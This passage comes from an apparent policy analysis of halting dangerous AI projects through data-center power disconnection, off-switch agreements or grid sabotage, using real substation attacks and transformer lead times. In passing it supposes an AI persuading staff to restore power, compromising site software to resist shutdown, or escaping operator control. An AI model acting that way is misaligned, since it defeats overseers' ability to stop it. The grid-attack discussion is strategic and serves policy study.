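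A short delay might matter more in a close race. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Delaney think American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. A 58-day delay could use up a large part of such a lead, although a 6-day delay would not. The same delay could also be valuable if two governments were close to an agreement and needed time to finish it.

An attack might nevertheless make that time less useful. The strike model paper predicts that a rival that has been attacked would move its most advanced projects into hardened facilities under military or intelligence control and prioritize AI capabilities that could protect it from further attacks. Although that prediction concerns physical strikes on data centers, an openly hostile attack on the power supply could provoke some of the same responses. Researchers would then have more time to make AI safe, but the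 two governments might be less willing to share what they learned or let each other inspect their work.

To avoid a last-minute contest over delay, MIRI suggests restricting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers before anyone begins the most dangerous development. States would find such limits easier to monitor and would have more time to respond to a violation. But the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

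## The case for agreed disconnection instead of damage

If damaging an AI project's power supply only delays the project, a government that can order the power off gets the same delay without breaking anything. Staff have time to save a checkpoint and preserve records of what the AI was doing, and the government can restore power the day the developer accepts its terms.

The one advantage of damage over disconnection is that nobody can undo it quickly. A government might want that if it feared that a defiant operator, or an employee persuaded by an AI system, would switch the power back on. But a government that controls the site can post guards instead and keep the option of restoring power. The case for disconnection is therefore very strong where a government can reach the switch, but weaker where the switch is in another country or nobody has the legal right to use it.

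### Who can order a large customer off the grid

Texas wrote such powers into law with Senate Bill 6, which covers large electricity users. The part on cutting their supply, the Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025), took effect on June 20, 2025. The bill's sponsor told legislators that demand on the main Texas grid could grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, from a peak of 86 GW in 2024. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, C.S.S.B. 6*, one aim was to protect households by making large users share in the cuts when power runs short. An energy company executive told the trade publication Utility Dive that millions of homes lost power during a winter storm in 2021 while nearby industrial sites kept running.

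The final text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* provides for three ways to reduce a large customer's demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, has a role in all three.

| Measure | Which customers | When | Must the computing stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cut | Those that connect at transmission voltage after 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities | When utilities have to cut off customers to protect the grid | Not if backup power can carry it |
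| Order to run backup generators or reduce demand | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts (MW) whose own generators can carry at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly every service it can buy on the market | No, if the generators can carry it |
| Paid reduction | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Only as far as the reduction requires |

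The utility and the customer must have a procedure and any necessary equipment for the compulsory cut in place before the site connects. The statute does not limit this measure to customers of 75 MW or more, although Utility Dive describes it that way.

These measures all respond to an actual or expected shortage of power. None of them lets anyone disconnect a site because of what its computers are doing.

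In July 2026 Texas's Public Utility Commission went further and required data centers to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. ERCOT, the grid operator, had counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 MW of such demand dropped off at once. A site that fails to stay connected normally has 90 days to investigate, another 90 to write a plan and 180 to carry it out. But according to an engineering firm quoted by Utility Dive, if ERCOT judges that the site poses an imminent risk to the grid, it can order the site off and keep it off until the owner complies.

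The industry disputes that power. The Data Center Coalition argued that the legislature had deliberately left retail customers outside ERCOT's authority, and a group of industrial electricity users argued similarly. The commission's staff replied that "delegated authority is sufficient" and that the commission's approval would provide it. The right to order a data center off the grid is therefore open to challenge even when the reason is an ordinary engineering problem.

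Federal rules of 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with connecting large customers to the grid. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider reforms for customers above 20 MW. POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) reports that in December FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to create new kinds of service for customers that sit beside a power plant and are willing to limit what they draw from the grid. FERC largely upheld that order in June 2026 and told PJM and the other grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for large customers, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

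Customers of these services accept limits in return for a connection, so the services give no official a general power to disconnect. FERC objected when PJM proposed to curtail large customers that did not bring matching new generation, finding that the proposal would intrude on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Federal emergency orders can be broader, but the one that covered PJM's data centers in May 2026 was about running backup generators.

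American law therefore already provides for the equipment and procedures needed to disconnect a data center, at least in Texas. But these rules do not authorize disconnection on the ground that an AI system is dangerous. To disconnect a data center for that reason, a government would need a new law or a general emergency power that a court would accept.

### Safety conditions on grid connection

Some AI safety advocates propose to provide that trigger when a data center applies for power. A very large site would have to disclose who owns it, who its main customers are, whether it will train or run the most advanced models, and how long it could run on backup power. Outside auditors would check the answers. Grid operators would connect the site once an authority with the right expertise had approved it, much as a utility connects a new building after an inspector has passed the wiring. The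 operators would not have to judge whether a model was safe.

The approval would need renewing, because installing a new model can make a site more dangerous without any visible change. In an emergency, a security or AI safety authority could certify that the site was contributing to a serious threat, and the utility would then cut its power. Advocates want a clear standard of evidence, time limits and a review afterwards. They also want shutdown procedures that people can carry out without relying on the software that runs the site, in case the AI has compromised it.

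Governments already attach conditions of this kind for other reasons. Ireland requires new data centers to provide generating capacity, and Singapore allocates data center capacity through a competition that favors green energy. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency computing, under which it can make customers reduce their demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A customer that obtained power for another purpose and then used it for cryptocurrency may have to pay additional costs. The tariff is a close precedent because it depends on what the computers do, though telling cryptocurrency mining from other work is easier than telling a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

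A state can also write shutdown terms into its approval of a particular site. In July 2026 Texas allowed an AI data center to locate beside a wind farm on condition that the site could reduce its demand rapidly in a grid emergency (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). Replacing "grid emergency" with "AI emergency" in such an order would be a small change in wording, but the regulator would need authority to make it, and somebody would have to decide when an AI emergency had begun.

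The advocates also have serious reservations. Electricity generation is less concentrated than chip production, so a developer could generate its own power, divide its work among smaller sites or move abroad. Cutting off a whole site could also interrupt hospitals, banks or telephone networks that rely on it, and might destroy evidence. Governments could abuse the disclosure rules to watch or censor people, or to favor particular companies. Energy regulators may lack both the authority and the desire to take on AI safety. For these reasons, they present grid conditions as one layer of protection among several, and recommend finding out which powers already exist before proposing a specific law.

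They also expect industry to weaken whatever rules emerge, and there is some evidence for this. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the Texas commission dropped a non-refundable fee and extended deadlines that it had proposed six months earlier. Safety conditions that delayed a connection would cost developers more than a fee. FERC's objection to PJM's plan suggests that a rule singling out AI sites could also be challenged as discriminatory unless a statute clearly allowed it.

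The strongest reason to adopt such conditions anyway is that, while the developer still wants something from the utility, a government can settle who may disconnect a site, what else depends on it and how its backup power works. During an emergency, officials would have to answer the same questions in hours, probably against the owner's objections.

### Joint off-switches between states

Domestic law does not help a government that fears a project in another country. Hendrycks and Khoja propose joint off-switches for this situation. Such a switch could act on the chips or on the power supply. If it acted on the power supply, the governments would first have to agree on who controls the switch.

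In the mildest version, each government keeps its own switches and promises to disconnect certain sites when the other asks, while foreign inspectors watch. This protects sovereignty, but the host can stall while it disputes the request. A stronger version gives each government a direct means of stopping the other's sites, which removes the delay but gives a rival control over part of the host's economy. As a compromise, the sites could run only while both governments kept renewing their consent, so either could stop them by withholding it.

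All of these versions require a good deal of verification:

- The list of sites has to be complete, including the smaller ones.
- The switch has to control every source of power at a site, including its own generators and batteries.
- It has to work, which both sides can confirm only by testing it from time to time.
- After a stop, the site has to stay off, and the developer must not simply move the work somewhere else.

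A meter that both sides trust can confirm that a site has stopped drawing power without revealing the model or its code. To judge whether the site broke the agreement in the first place, inspectors would also need to know something about the work done there, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues call for transparency into data centers.

Either government might refuse such an agreement. A rival could use the switch in an unrelated crisis, when hospitals and armed forces most needed their computers, or stop a harmless project by mistake. Criminals might gain access to the switch, and inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets. The United States has far more AI hardware than China, so it would probably put more computing at risk. China might see an agreement to stop the most advanced projects as a way to preserve an American lead. Each government would also suspect the other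 of keeping a hidden site.

Limits on use could reduce some of these fears. Suppose each side could stop the other's listed sites twice a year, for seven days at a time. A site could then lose at most 14 days a year to misuse, or 3.8% of its computing time. Requiring the side that orders a stop to shut down a similar share of its own sites would discourage frivolous use, although a state that was far behind might gladly accept the shutdown. A week could be long enough to send inspectors and begin talks, but it would not hold back a determined developer for long, so the two sides would still have to agree on what happens when the sites come back on.

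A government could also sign an off-switch agreement and then refuse to stop when asked. The other side would then have to resort to sanctions or sabotage, so the agreement depends in part on the threat it is meant to replace. It can still make an attack less likely, because a refusal to stop is far clearer evidence of bad intent than a satellite image of a busy data center.

### When the switch is out of reach

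If a domestic operator refuses an order to shut down and its site uses the public grid, the utility can cut the supply without the operator's help. Backup power may keep the servers running for a time, so the government also needs authority over the generators and their fuel. It can seek a court order, fine the company, and send police to carry out the shutdown. A site with its own power plant is harder to disconnect because no utility can cut its supply, but officials who have taken control of the plant can shut it down in the normal way and would gain nothing by damaging it. Physical disabling becomes a separate option only if armed resistance keeps officials out or the danger is too immediate to wait until they get in.

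A dispute over who has the right to disconnect a data center calls for an emergency hearing or a clearer statute, not damage to the power supply. An official who may not lawfully switch off a customer's power is very unlikely to have the right to destroy the equipment that supplies it. A court might take weeks to rule, which could be too late to prevent harm, and that is a reason to pass the statute in advance.

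A foreign site is the hardest case, though how hard depends on the host government. A friendly host can order the disconnection itself, and one that agrees but lacks the means can ask for help. If a company based in the worried state owns or rents the site, that state can order the company to stop the work. It can also restrict the sale of chips and spare parts, impose sanctions, or offer the host something in return for a pause. These measures take time, and a host that believes it is close to a decisive advantage may resist all of them.

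Physical disabling remains a distinct option when the host refuses to disconnect the site, no company within the worried state's jurisdiction controls it, and no working agreement covers it. MAIM is designed for this situation, which may well describe the most advanced projects of two rival powers. Agreed disconnection cannot replace the threat of sabotage there until the rivals reach an agreement. Even so, a temporary disruption that breaks nothing would come before damage, though it too would risk retaliation. Damage would achieve more than such a disruption only if the outage had to last longer than the operators would need to restore service with their existing equipment.

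## What the Metcalf and Moore County attacks show about damage and repair

The case for physical disabling over a temporary disruption depends on how long damage keeps the power off. The usual evidence is two attacks on the American grid. At Metcalf, in California, repairs cost more than $15 million, but almost nobody lost power. In Moore County, North Carolina, about 45,000 customers lost power, and restoring it to all of them took four days.

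### Metcalf: costly damage, almost no outage

Early on April 16, 2013, unknown attackers damaged the Metcalf substation near San Jose, part of the high-voltage transmission grid owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014), a presentation by the state's utility regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, puts restoration costs at $15.4 million and lists no outages.

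Most accounts mention 17 damaged transformers. PG&E said 17 of the site's 23 transformers were out of commission, according to SFBay's *PG&E fined after substation breach*. The regulator also lists 17 pieces of equipment, but only 13 are transformers. By either count, a major substation lost more than half of its transformers in one night.

Customers experienced this mainly as a request to save electricity. On the same day, the state's grid operator, California ISO, issued *Flex-Alert for Northern CA Only* (2013), which asked homes and businesses around San Jose to cut their use until midnight. The damage had reduced how much power the high-voltage grid could carry into the area, so operators also drew more electricity from nearby power plants. Some reports mention short outages in neighborhoods close to the substation, which the regulator's summary does not mention. But an expert at the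 Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, said that the big customers had not noticed.

The grid kept operating during the weeks it took to replace the damaged parts at Metcalf. A member of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce later warned that the attack could have caused serious outages under slightly different conditions. The appeal to save power supports this warning, because an operator with ample spare capacity would not have needed to make it. Metcalf is therefore good evidence that redundancy can absorb a great deal of damage, but weaker evidence that it will always prevent outages.

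### Moore County: four days without power

On the evening of Saturday, December 3, 2022, an attack damaged two distribution substations in Moore County and cut power to most of the county. Duke Energy (2022) put the number of customers initially affected at approximately 45,000. News reports gave various totals, often about 40,000, partly because crews were already reconnecting customers while reporters were counting. By Monday, Duke Energy had restored power to nearly 7,000 customers, leaving 38,000 without it. A customer is an account, usually a household or a business, so the number of people affected was larger.

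Some of the equipment was beyond repair, so crews worked around the clock to replace several large pieces and test them before reconnecting anyone. On Wednesday morning about 23,000 customers, half of the original total, still had no power. By four that afternoon only about 1,200 were without it. Duke Energy had told customers to prepare for an outage that could last until Thursday, but it restored everyone by the end of Wednesday.

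The local hospital and one town's water and sewer services ran on generators. Schools closed for four days, and the county imposed a nightly curfew. An 87-year-old woman who depended on an oxygen machine at night died during the outage. In August 2023 the state's chief medical examiner ruled her death a homicide because the loss of power had stopped the machine and contributed to her death.

Duke Energy gave no repair cost when it announced that power was back, so the repair costs of the Moore County and Metcalf attacks cannot be compared. Even a known repair cost would not have included the closed schools, the lost business or the death.

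### Why damage and outage are different quantities

Damage is what crews have to repair, while the size of an outage depends on how many customers lose power and for how long. In Moore County, 45,000 customers lost power for up to four days. Because some got it back early, the outage came to somewhat less than 180,000 customer-days. The Metcalf outage was close to zero customer-days.

Redundancy accounts for much of the difference. In *Security and Resilience for California Electric Distribution Infrastructure*, Battis, Kurtovich and O'Donnell (2018) explain that a single distribution substation usually serves a fairly small share of a utility's customers, and that another substation can take over its lines where the network allows it. They conclude that even a coordinated attack on these substations would be unlikely to cause widespread failures.

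Moore County is consistent with that conclusion, since the outage did not spread across the state. But the conclusion concerns the grid as a whole, and local residents still lost power because the alternative routes could not carry the load. Redundancy also differs between utilities, and Battis and colleagues were writing about California.

The number of customers who lose power is also a poor predictor of how long the outage lasts. A fire at a substation in San Francisco cut off 130,000 customers, nearly three times as many as in Moore County, yet most got power back within six to eight hours, according to T&D World's *PG&E Continues Restoration Efforts Following Substation Fire Impacting 130,000 Customers*. Investigators had not announced a cause, but equipment failure starts most fires of this kind.

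A government considering an attack on a rival's power supply therefore can't easily predict the result. It might face the full diplomatic consequences for damage that stops nothing, as at Metcalf, or it might black out a county while aiming at one customer. Even a complete loss of grid power might not stop the servers immediately, because data centers have backup power.

### What neither attack can show

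Neither attack targeted a data center, and a large one needs much more power than Moore County lost. If each customer there drew 1.2 kilowatts, about the average for an American household, the outage removed roughly 54 megawatts of demand. A data center with 1 GW of IT power would need more than 20 times as much. A utility can often reconnect households a few thousand at a time over whatever routes it has left, while a very large site may need a route of matching size before it can run at full load. But the site's owner can restart part of it first, and can pay for extra connections that no rural county could afford.

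No one has shown that a state was responsible for either attack. The Metcalf attackers had not been caught by 2018, when Battis and colleagues wrote. In Moore County, investigators considered domestic extremism as a motive. A state would probably have more resources than either group of attackers and could strike again after crews finished repairs. Both utilities made their repairs in peacetime, with suppliers and neighboring companies able to help, and neither had to repair the same equipment twice.

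The Metcalf and Moore County attacks are famous because they were unusual. Battis and colleagues found that most physical security incidents on California's local networks were vandalism, copper theft and trespassing. Two well-known attacks cannot show how often serious damage leads to a long outage, but they do show that it can cause anything from no outage to one lasting several days, even in one country with similar equipment and rules.

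### Berlin: power in four days, repairs in a year

A more recent case in Germany shows the difference between restoring power and repairing the equipment. Early on January 3, 2026, an arson attack damaged power cables in southwest Berlin. It cut off about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses, according to *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) by the grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin. About as many customers lost power as in Moore County. Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 100,000. The outage was the city's longest since the Second World War, according to The Star's *Power fully restored after five-day blackout in southwestern Berlin* (2026).

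Stromnetz Berlin's timetable shows that nearly everyone had power again after about 104 hours and the last customers after about 110, although the company describes the restoration as taking less than 100 hours.

The city government gave a more detailed account in reply to a member of the Berlin parliament, in Brousek's *Krisenmanagement des Senats bei Stromausfall II* (2026). On the evening of January 5, the third day of the outage, 27,200 households were still without power. Crews reconnected another 7,300 over the next day and a half, leaving about 19,900, or 44% of the original number. A temporary power line came into service on January 7 and restored power to almost all the rest in about three hours.

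The temporary line ended the outage without repairing the damage. Stromnetz Berlin added another temporary line within days as a precaution. It expects to use both until it has rebuilt the original connection, which it hopes to do by the end of 2026. If the rebuilding takes until then, it will have taken almost 80 times as long as the outage. The company also plans to keep adding connections to the district until 2030.

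Below-freezing temperatures in Berlin slowed the first days of work because crews could repair some damaged parts only when it was warmer, according to Lidovky.cz's *Tisíce domácností a podniků zůstává v Berlíně bez elektřiny* (2026). The operator had expected to restore power on Thursday at the earliest but did so on Wednesday. By Monday, 46 of the district's 47 care facilities already had electricity, some of it probably from emergency generators that the operator had sent to priority sites. An earlier arson attack in the southeast of the city, in September 2025, had left 50,000 people without power for 60 hours.

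| | Metcalf, April 2013 | Moore County, December 2022 | Berlin, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who lost power | None, by the regulator's account | About 45,000 | About 47,600 |
| Time until the last customer had power | No outage recorded | About 4 days | About 4.6 days |
| Time to mend the damage | Weeks | About 4 days | Almost a year, as planned |
| Reported cost | $15.4 million for restoration | Duke Energy announced no repair cost | Nearly €900,000 in hotel refunds alone |

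The hotel refunds in the last column come from RTL's *Mega-Blackout in Berlin kostet 900.000 Euro!* (2026), which reports that the city examined more than 3,000 claims. The refunds cover a small part of the total. Homes with gas or oil heating also went cold, because modern heating systems need electric pumps. The city government kept no count of the resulting damage or injuries, since nobody was required to report them. Estimates of outage harm are often too low for this reason.

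The Berlin case, like the American ones, provides little evidence of what a state could do. A domestic group calling itself Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and said its target was the fossil fuel economy. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. In July 2026, Mandurino reported that investigators had apparently identified suspects.

The city's expert commission (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues) still calls the attack a wake-up call in *Resilienz in Berlin* (2026). According to InternetUA's *Масштабний блекаут у Берліні визнали наслідком терористичного нападу* (2026), the commission judged that the city had dealt with this outage within days but was poorly prepared for one that was larger, lasted longer or came with other kinds of attack. Four days may therefore be a fair estimate for one attack on a well-equipped city in peacetime, but not for a campaign.

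### How long a new transformer takes

The most pessimistic estimates of repair time start from the lead time for a new transformer, which is the wait between ordering it and receiving it. For large transformers, the average lead time rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*. Its survey for the second quarter of 2025 found averages of 128 to 144 weeks, depending on the type of unit, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*.

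Later figures vary. In September 2025, Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) found signs of improvement but still reported waits of two to three years. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports waits of well over 24 months in most major markets in March 2026, and 36 to 48 months for some specialized units, compared with 7 to 14 months before the pandemic. In May 2026, ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cited analysts at the accounting firm PwC who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

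Some of these figures are averages and others are the longest waits in the market, so the four-year figure does not prove that the typical wait nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026. Under all of them, a buyer starting from nothing should expect to wait about two years or more.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the engineering drawings, so even by his estimate a replacement would take more than a year. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver earns a margin of 12% to 15% on each sale, which gives him a reason to say this, and POWER found his claim hard to check. But utilities have lengthy approval rules, and a government that treated a replacement as an emergency could waive some of them.

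The supply of power transformers should grow, because manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion since 2023 to new or larger factories in North America, several of which should open in 2027 or 2028. Demand is growing too, partly because of data centers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply would fall 30% short of demand in 2025.

### Why a lead time is not an outage

In Moore County, Duke Energy replaced several large pieces of equipment in four days, so it already had replacements or could get them quickly. If every destroyed transformer had to come from a factory on an ordinary order, the county would have been without power for a year or more. At Metcalf, the grid kept customers supplied without the damaged equipment. Berlin bypassed the damage with a temporary line. An outage lasts as long as a factory's lead time only when all of these options fail and nobody can divert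 a unit meant for somewhere else.

Utilities prepare for transformer losses by sharing spares. In the United States, members of the industry's Spare Transformer Equipment Program, set up in 2006, must sell spare units to another member that loses transformers in a terrorist attack, provided the president has declared an emergency. Other arrangements help utilities find spares after ordinary accidents. California's regulator encourages mutual aid agreements and careful records of where spare parts are, according to Battis (2019), in *Physical Security of Electric Distribution Assets*.

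Sharing spare transformers has limits. POWER describes large power transformers as highly customized, so one utility's spare may not suit another. A shared stock also works best when only one member needs it. Several attacks within a few weeks could use up the units that fit, and the transformer shortage makes replacing them slow and expensive.

Utilities keep transformers on trailers that can stand in for a damaged unit, though these tend to be smaller than the largest fixed ones. Generators are easier to move but carry much less load. Berlin's fire brigade had 36 mobile generator sets, according to the city government, which reserved such equipment for critical sites and turned down offers to sell it more. These generators could keep a care home running but could not supply 45,000 households, and a gigawatt data center would need even more power.

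Data center developers may have another source of spares. ESS News reports that they compete with utilities for slots at transformer factories, and a developer with several sites under construction is likely to have transformers on order or already delivered. It could use one to repair a damaged site and accept a delay at a site that had not yet opened. This would postpone the loss rather than prevent it, but existing chips would be running again sooner.

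### What these repair times mean for an AI project

The earlier worked example assumed an outage of 60 days at a site with 10% of a project's compute and two days of backup power. Real outages and lead times can replace that assumption. If work can move freely, the delay in days is again:

0.10 × (days of outage − 2)

| Length of outage | Delay if work can move freely | Delay if the run cannot move |
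|---|---|---|
| 4 days, as in Moore County | 0.2 days | Up to 2 days |
| 60 days, as in the earlier example | 5.8 days | Up to 58 days |
| 14 months, Tarver's longer figure | 42 days | Up to 424 days |
| 128 weeks, the 2025 survey average | 89 days | Up to 894 days |
| 4 years, the longest wait in the 2026 figures | 146 days | Up to 1,459 days |

An outage like the one in Moore County would barely affect the project. If the developer could move its work, even a four-year wait would delay the project by less than five months, which is under the six-month threshold that Delaney uses.

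The last column is unrealistic for the longer outages, because no developer would leave a training run waiting 894 days when it could ship the chips to another site or build a new one. The strike model discussed earlier suggests that new hardware would make up for a loss of this size long before then. The figures for 128 weeks and four years are therefore upper limits on the effect of losing one power supply, and they apply only if nobody finds a spare, a bypass or a substitute site.

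The likely range for a single attack is narrower, from no delay to perhaps a few months. The upper end depends on how scarce spare transformers and spare electricity are in the country attacked. Published American lead times for transformers are a poor guide to China, which has a large transformer industry.

### Ukraine: repair under repeated attack

Ukraine has had to repair its grid while Russia kept attacking it, whereas the American and German utilities each faced one attack at a time. Russia began large-scale strikes on the electricity system in October 2022. A wave of strikes on November 23 cut power to most of the country for a time and disconnected its nuclear plants from the grid, but operators reconnected the plants within days. By April 2023, supply had recovered enough for the government to allow electricity exports again, six months after it stopped them.

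The recovery ended in the spring of 2024, when heavy strikes resumed. That June, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had knocked out 9 GW of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. Households went back to scheduled power cuts of many hours a day. Attacks continued in the following winters.

Ukraine's experience supports both sides of the argument about delay. Crews repeatedly restored service faster than the scale of the damage suggested, helped by donated equipment from abroad and electricity imports over the European grid, which Ukraine had joined in March 2022. A country at war with its neighbors might not get such help. But each round of strikes left Ukraine with less spare capacity for the next, repairs eventually fell behind, and electricity was rationed for years.

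A sustained campaign like the one against Ukraine's grid would mean war, and the attacker could no longer call its action a limited warning. Even then, the AI project might not be the first to suffer. The government under attack could ration electricity and, if it considered the project vital, supply the data center while cutting off households. Ukraine's blackouts are therefore better evidence of how such a campaign affects civilians than of how it would affect a protected computing project.

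### Rules since 2013

After the Metcalf attack, American regulators concentrated on damage that could spread. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid standards, to write rules on physical security. According to Battis and colleagues, the resulting standard, CIP-014, covers sites whose loss could set off a chain of failures elsewhere on the grid. In practice these are certain transmission substations. Their owners must assess the risk, prepare a security plan, and have outside reviewers check both.

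California went further in January 2019 and became the first state to adopt physical security rules for local distribution networks. Its regulator considered fortifying every substation but rejected this as far too expensive. Most substations serve few enough customers, and have enough alternatives, that quick repair is a better use of the money. Battis describes the resulting policy as redundancy and spare parts for most sites, with extra protection only for those critical to the grid or serving essential customers. Utilities had 30 months to submit their plans and must review them every five years.

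Metcalf and Berlin support that choice, since redundancy or a bypass helped customers in both places more than quick repair of the damaged equipment could have. Moore County supports it only in part. Quick repair limited the outage to four days, but at least one resident could not go that long without power.

Rules do not guarantee good security. In August 2014, more than a year after the original attack, thieves broke into the Metcalf substation, and the CPUC found that PG&E had not trained its security staff well enough, SFBay reported. California utilities also resisted giving the regulator their security plans, saying the information was too sensitive. The regulator insisted on getting the reports, but the public cannot see them. Outsiders, including foreign governments, therefore have little reliable information about how quickly a particular customer would get its power back.

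The Moore County attack led FERC to ask whether CIP-014 was still adequate. NERC reported in April 2023 that the evidence did not justify extending the standard to more substations, but that owners needed clearer and more consistent methods for assessing risk. NERC then began revising the standard. The existing version stays in force until FERC approves a new one.

Whatever the revision contains, CIP-014 is meant to keep the loss of one site from bringing down a large part of the grid. A county or a single large customer can lose power even if the standard works as intended. A data center owner that wants a more secure supply has to arrange it with the utility and usually has to pay for it.

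## Whether losing grid power would stop the AI system

A data center that loses grid power may keep its servers running for days on backup power. Even if the servers stop, the AI system may not stop with them. The effect depends on whether the site was training a model, serving one to customers or hosting a system that its operators no longer controlled.

### How backup power takes over

Servers and their cooling equipment are sensitive to even brief voltage drops, so data centers rely on an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches to batteries as soon as grid power drops or fails. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that the batteries supply power through short disturbances or, in a complete outage, until a backup generator starts. Some sites use a flywheel for the same purpose.

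Data center batteries typically last 10 to 15 minutes at full load, according to *Facility Requirements for AI Data Centers*, an unofficial study guide. That fits NERC's description, though a study guide is weak evidence about the largest sites.

Operators commonly keep enough generator fuel on site for one to three days and arrange further deliveries, so the two days of backup power in the earlier worked example is a reasonable assumption for a well-equipped site. With deliveries, such a site could have kept running throughout the Moore County or Berlin outage.

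Running a very large site on diesel generators for months would be much harder. Generators produce roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon of diesel, so supplying 1 GW would take about 1.7 million gallons a day, or close to 200 tanker trucks. Backup power therefore protects a large site well against an outage of days, but poorly against the much longer outage that follows if no spare transformer or bypass is available.

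### The Virginia event of July 2024

An accident in Virginia showed how readily data centers disconnect from the grid. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, lightning protection on a high-voltage line failed. Automatic controls repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, but data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected, more than 25 times the estimated demand lost in Moore County.

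NERC found that all of this demand came from data centers, and that their own controls had moved it to backup power; utility equipment had disconnected none of it. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours, although the voltage had recovered almost at once. Controls at many of the sites count voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, keep the site on backup power until staff switch it back by hand.

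These events are becoming larger. On July 22, 2026, another line failed in northern Virginia, and data centers disconnected about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid, according to PJM, nearly 4% of the total it was serving. The first sites to disconnect caused the voltage to rise, which led a second group to disconnect.

Such an event can pass almost unnoticed inside a data center. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". He wants the industry to change its settings because they cause trouble for the grid, but he does not doubt that the settings protect the servers.

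Neither Virginia event tested backup power for long, since the sites could have returned to the grid soon after the fault. But both suggest that a state would find it hard to tell whether an attack had worked, because demand on the grid falls in the same way whether servers shut down or switch to generators. An attacker could see demand drop by a gigawatt and wrongly conclude that it had halted a training run.

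### Why training may have less backup

A site built for training may have no generators. O'Neil (2025), in *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments*, summarizes a discussion between the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers for reliability, and managers from ten organizations. The institute described training as a batch process that happens before a model produces any value. The managers agreed that resilience matters more once the model is serving customers.

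Customers notice at once when a chatbot stops answering, but they are unlikely to notice a failed training run (Uptime Institute, 2025). The failure still costs the developer money, because expensive processors stand idle and have to repeat some of their work. But the developer may decide that this costs less than a full set of backup generators.

Some designers have already left generators out of facilities for AI training, according to TechRadar's *Why AI is re-designing data center architecture*. Such a site would stop within minutes of losing grid power, though it might save a checkpoint in that time if its software reacted quickly enough.

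Other developers are buying more protection. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* describes many new AI-ready data centers with full 2N redundancy, meaning two complete sets of equipment that can each carry the whole load. Such a site may serve customers as well as train models, and serving customers could justify the cost.

Uptime Institute's *AI Training and Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025) found a similar spread among 69 data center owners and operators that train AI in their own or rented facilities, from fully duplicated systems to no resilience requirement for training. Few respondents are likely to be leading AI developers, so the survey is better evidence of varied practice than of what the largest sites do.

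The managers' discussion also included a warning that the failure of an entire site could lose the model and force the developer to start again. This would happen only if no checkpoint survived in durable storage. A developer with good checkpoints has less reason to pay for generators, so the easiest training sites to stop are probably those whose owners expect to lose the least from an outage. O'Neil adds that training may need more protection as companies retrain their models more often.

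### Sites with their own power plants

Losing the grid would not stop a site with a power plant that can carry its whole load. Few such plants exist so far. The roughly 2 GW running in mid-2026 was less than the two largest AI sites would need together at peak.

The Uptime Institute reports that data centers are increasingly using gas turbines, fuel cells and large batteries for backup power instead of diesel generators. A turbine with a steady fuel supply can carry a load far longer than a generator running on a tank of diesel. But some of the new designs are less resilient in order to lower costs and speed up construction, so a site with modern equipment is not always harder to stop.

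More on-site generation would make the public grid a less useful target for a state that wanted to interrupt AI work. It would also create more of the targets Hendrycks prefers, which are power plants that serve only one data center. A site that kept a large enough grid connection could switch to the grid if its own plant failed.

### What stops when the servers stop

If all power fails, a training run halts, and the unfinished model cannot operate while its processors are off. The run can later resume from a checkpoint, as runs do after an ordinary hardware failure.

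A model that serves customers is much less dependent on one building. Developers often run copies of a popular model at several large data centers, and O'Neil notes that companies may also run models at small sites close to their users. When one site loses power, the others can take over some or all of its work.

The effect of losing power at one site depends on how many sites share the work. Suppose a company serves a model from 20 equal sites, each 80% busy. If one loses power, the other 19 can absorb its work and will be 84% busy. With only three sites, the model would still run, but the remaining two would receive 120% of the requests they could handle, so about a sixth of requests would have to wait or fail.

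An attack on one site's power supply is therefore a poor way to withdraw a deployed model from use. The company that runs the model can switch it off everywhere, and its government can order it to do so. If the company has published the weights, neither can withdraw the copies others have downloaded.

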